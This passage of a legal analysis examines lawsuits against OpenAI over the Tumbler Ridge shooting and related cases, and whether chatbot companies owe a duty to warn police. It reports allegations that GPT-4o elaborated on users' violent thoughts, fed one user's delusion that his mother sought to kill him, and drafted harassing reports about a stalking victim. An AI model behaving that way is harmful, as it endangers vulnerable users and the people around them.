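On 2 September another 30 plaintiffs sued OpenAI, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September. It too alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming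 OpenAI In School Shooting*).

OpenAI responded in September with dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. It argued that the police officers, mental-health workers and school officials whose evidence matters are in Canada, where a California court cannot compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). OpenAI also said that the case raises questions about the province's own policies on policing, mental-health treatment and firearms (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

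The argument about witnesses is strongest on causation. The plaintiffs must show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented the attack eight months later, which depends on what Canadian officers would have done. In *Tarasoff*, the police spoke to Poddar and released him. But the evidence about what OpenAI's employees knew is mostly in California. British Columbia's decision to sue in California also weakens OpenAI's claim to be protecting the province's interests.

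If OpenAI wins these motions, the court will not have decided whether the company owed a duty. The plaintiffs could sue again in Canada, where *Tarasoff* is not binding. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), Canada's Supreme Court held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a teenager whom a drunken guest paralysed in a car crash. But it recognised that a duty to act can arise for a defendant that creates or controls an obvious risk, or for a business with responsibilities to the public, such as a bar. A chatbot company looks more like the bar than like the party's hosts, although a bartender can see directly how drunk a customer is.

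### Unsealing the conversations

OpenAI also wanted to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest in access. Corley called a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the media had already published many of the exchanges. Conversations about weapons and explosives remain sealed for now, and Corley gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for those conversations.

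OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

One central issue in her order is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", but the order does not say what OpenAI knew. If the logs confirm that description, OpenAI's systems held information about the user's vulnerability as well as about violence. The logs may also show whether the user ever identified a target.

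### Whether OpenAI is like a therapist

A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on 7 December. IT之家 reports that the company denies having a therapist's special duty to warn, which arises when a patient explicitly threatens a particular person. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

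The comparison with a therapist partly supports the plaintiffs. People tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist, and OpenAI can read the messages and close the account. But a therapist takes on a patient and uses professional training to assess that person's condition, while OpenAI provides a general service to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom want help with something else. OpenAI's control was also limited, since she got around the ban by opening another account, but this matters less because Poddar's therapists could not fully control an outpatient either.

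The second requirement may be harder to meet. According to Fortune (2026), violent language in conversations with AI is often diffuse and does not identify a target. If Van Rootselaar wrote about shootings in general, her case resembles *Thompson* more than *Tarasoff*. A threat against one small school would fall between the two, because the group of possible victims would be small enough to protect even if nobody could tell which students were in danger.

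OpenAI can also cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a man died after buying drugs from a dealer he met through a website. A federal appeals court held that the site owed him no duty merely because it had helped users communicate. That reasoning applies poorly to a chatbot, which writes half of the conversation.

Besides the failure to call the police, the plaintiffs therefore allege that GPT-4o, the model she used, was defective because it accepted and elaborated on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. A court that agreed could find a duty without any special relationship. OpenAI can cite its figures in answer to this claim, but like the referrals in Adam Raine's case, they are also a record of warning signs. The figures do not show how many of those signs any employee saw.

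The company also disputes that an update in autumn 2025 gave her easier access to violent content. It says that after several safety messages she complained about the new version, wrote that she would switch to other AI tools, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. This would weaken the claim that the chatbot drove the attack, but it is less relevant to whether OpenAI should have reported what its staff allegedly read in June.

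The suits also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. Under *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that claim requires conscious participation in the wrong. Even a very careless decision not to call the police is weak evidence of such participation. As of early December 2026, no ruling on any of the motions to dismiss has been publicly reported.

### Two attacks with less specific knowledge

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known of his plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

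"Could not have known" is a stronger claim than "did not know" because it also denies constructive knowledge. A court testing that claim would have to examine what the gunman wrote and how a reasonable monitoring system would have assessed it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI can hardly say that it could not have known about the user, because it banned her, but it can still say that it did not foresee the attack.

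*Tarasoff* may be of little use to the Florida plaintiff. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeal court declined to adopt its rule, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. A later Florida statute does, though, require psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police. Her better argument is probably the one Judge Conway accepted in *Garcia*, that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

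The suits over Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, allege that OpenAI had even broader knowledge. Soelberg killed her in Connecticut on 5 August 2025, after hundreds of hours using GPT-4o. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his estate's claim that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. The estate also claims that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was risky for mentally ill users and rushed or ignored its safety procedures before releasing the model.

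When Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026 to halt the federal suit, he explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about. The risk that Soelberg would harm himself may differ from the risk that he would harm his mother. A company might have studied suicide among its users in detail and still know little about delusions that lead to violence. Seeborg was deciding only whether the state case made the federal one unnecessary, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal court may step aside for that reason only in "exceptional" circumstances. The ruling is therefore not evidence that OpenAI knew of either risk.

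Ranked by what people at OpenAI allegedly knew before the attack, from most to least specific, the three cases are:

| Attack | Alleged knowledge | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Staff had read one user's conversations and thought the police should know | Whether anyone could have identified the victims |
| Florida State University | One user's conversations contained signs of danger | Whether OpenAI could have recognised his plan |
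| Adams and Soelberg | The model was dangerous for mentally ill users as a group | Whether OpenAI foresaw violence against others |

If a company counts as knowing everything its software has stored, Soelberg's case could instead be closer to *Tarasoff* than the Tumbler Ridge cases are. His conversations allegedly cast his own mother as an enemy, which would make her an identifiable potential victim.

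### A flag, a reader and a decision

A flag is a computer's classification of some text. Under American agency law, a company generally knows what its employees learn in doing their jobs, but a program is a tool, not an employee. A flag that nobody has read is therefore poor evidence of actual knowledge, though it can still give the company reason to know, as Adam Raine's scores might.

The strength of a flag as evidence depends on its accuracy. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Only about 1 in 11,000 flagged users is planning an attack. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless users and wrongly clear one attacker, about 1,000 harmless people and 8 attackers remain flagged. Each remaining user still has only about a 0.8% chance of being an attacker.

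Odds like these would not prove actual malice, but negligence does not require the danger to be probable. A 0.8% chance that someone will commit a mass shooting is much higher than the risk from an ordinary user. It could justify a closer look or a call to the police, though it would not justify treating all 1,008 people as criminals.

Human review of a flagged user's messages changes the company's legal position more than it changes the odds of violence. Once an employee whose job is to assess threats has read the messages, the company has actual knowledge of their contents. In a negligence case, it would usually not matter that the employee never told the chief executive, whereas a libel plaintiff must prove what the people responsible for the publication believed.

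Managers' reasons for a decision are also evidence about fault. If managers at OpenAI rejected a recommendation to call the police to protect the company's image, as the suits allege, a jury could find that they consciously disregarded the danger and award punitive damages. If they weighed the evidence honestly and judged the threat too vague, the decision could help the company. The *Tarasoff* court gave therapists room for professional judgment and warned against finding them negligent just because they turned out to be wrong.

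### The stalking victim who warned OpenAI

A California woman's suit shows how these stages can point in different directions. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. These events are her allegations:

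- Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity.
- He appealed. OpenAI upheld the ban after what it called a careful review, then reversed itself the next day and apologised for the inconvenience.
- He sent OpenAI's safety team one of the reports attacking her.
- On 13 November she sent OpenAI a notice that named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban.
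- OpenAI called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action that she could see.
- In January 2026 the police arrested him on charges including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

The August flag was evidence that he might be violent, but someone who reviewed it would not necessarily have learned that he was harassing a former girlfriend. The reversal is also ambiguous, because staff may have found that the software had made a mistake or may have given in to a persistent customer. Her own notice is much better evidence, because it identified both the user and the victim, and OpenAI replied to it.

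If these allegations are true, OpenAI knew more about this victim than about those in any of the three killing cases. A duty to warn would have done little for her, since she already knew she was in danger. She wanted OpenAI to ban the user, give her his conversations, and alert the police and any other potential victims. Her lawyers rely mainly on ordinary negligence. They cite *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer stopped a car in the middle of a motorway and a truck hit it. The officer owed the passengers a duty because he had exposed them to other drivers' foreseeable carelessness.

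OpenAI agreed to suspend the account before the hearing. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). An emergency order like this does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

### Whether liability would discourage monitoring

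The strongest evidence in the Tumbler Ridge cases exists because OpenAI looked for dangerous users. A company that did not monitor its users would have had no flag, review or argument among its staff. Fortune warns that a duty to act on worrying content could lead companies to monitor less, on the theory that they cannot be liable for what they do not know.

Federal law already has a rule with this weakness. An online provider that gains actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearinghouse but need not search for it. Many companies search anyway, which suggests that the legal incentive not to search is not decisive. But software can match a known illegal image far more reliably than it can tell a plan from a fantasy, so companies would have stronger reasons to stop looking for violent intentions.

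Courts can reduce the incentive not to monitor by asking what a careful company would have looked for. *Tarasoff* treated a therapist who should have recognised the danger like one who did. On that approach, a chatbot company that switched off its monitoring could not be accused of ignoring a flag, but plaintiffs could still argue that it should have flagged the user. If competitors kept monitoring, that would be evidence against the company.

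This answer works only if the company owes a duty whether or not it monitors. If a court bases the special relationship on OpenAI's practice of reading and assessing its users' messages, a company could avoid the duty by not reading them. A better basis for any duty would be the service itself, which involves long private conversations with people the company knows may be in crisis. Even then, the plaintiff would have to prove what monitoring would have found, which is much harder when nobody kept a record.

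A legislature could instead protect companies that monitor carefully. California does something similar for therapists, who meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police about a threat. A company that reviewed serious flags promptly and reported clear threats could receive the same protection, including for honest mistakes. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that he favours mandatory reporting laws because he does not trust the company to make these decisions.

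### Privacy and false alarms

Reporting a user means showing private conversations to the police. Lawfare treats the tension between protecting victims and users' privacy as a central problem in applying *Tarasoff* to AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* discusses a proposal to impose the duty to warn on AI psychotherapy apps. It finds the legal argument plausible, but its title raises the possibility that ordinary devices would also have to report on their owners.

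Concern for users' privacy can also serve the company's interests. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations. Secrecy after an attack protects the user but also keeps evidence about the company's conduct from the public, whereas the privacy at stake before an attack is mostly that of people who will never hurt anyone.

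In the hypothetical service above, the reviewers would report about 1,000 harmless people to the police along with 8 attackers. The harmless people would include novelists, teenagers with morbid interests, and people describing thoughts that frighten them. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. The Walrus' *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* argues that chatbots are much worse at recognising real danger than people assume. If companies were liable only for missed attacks, they would also have reason to report too many users, since the harm from a false alarm would fall on somebody else.

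Users who expect to be reported may stop confiding in the chatbot. Justice Clark made a similar objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, predicting that patients would avoid treatment and that violence would increase. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states with different rules and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. The estimate is a reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives, though comparisons between states can miss other causes, and a chatbot may do less to prevent violence than a therapist does.

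OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Requiring both imminence and credibility would avoid most false alarms, but it could exclude a case like Van Rootselaar's, because an attack eight months away is not imminent. A threshold based on how serious and specific the threat is would fit *Tarasoff* better, since Poddar told his psychologist about his plan some two months before he carried it out. When a user's messages are alarming but vague, a company could respond without involving the police, for example by having a trained reviewer follow the account and checking whether a banned user has returned.
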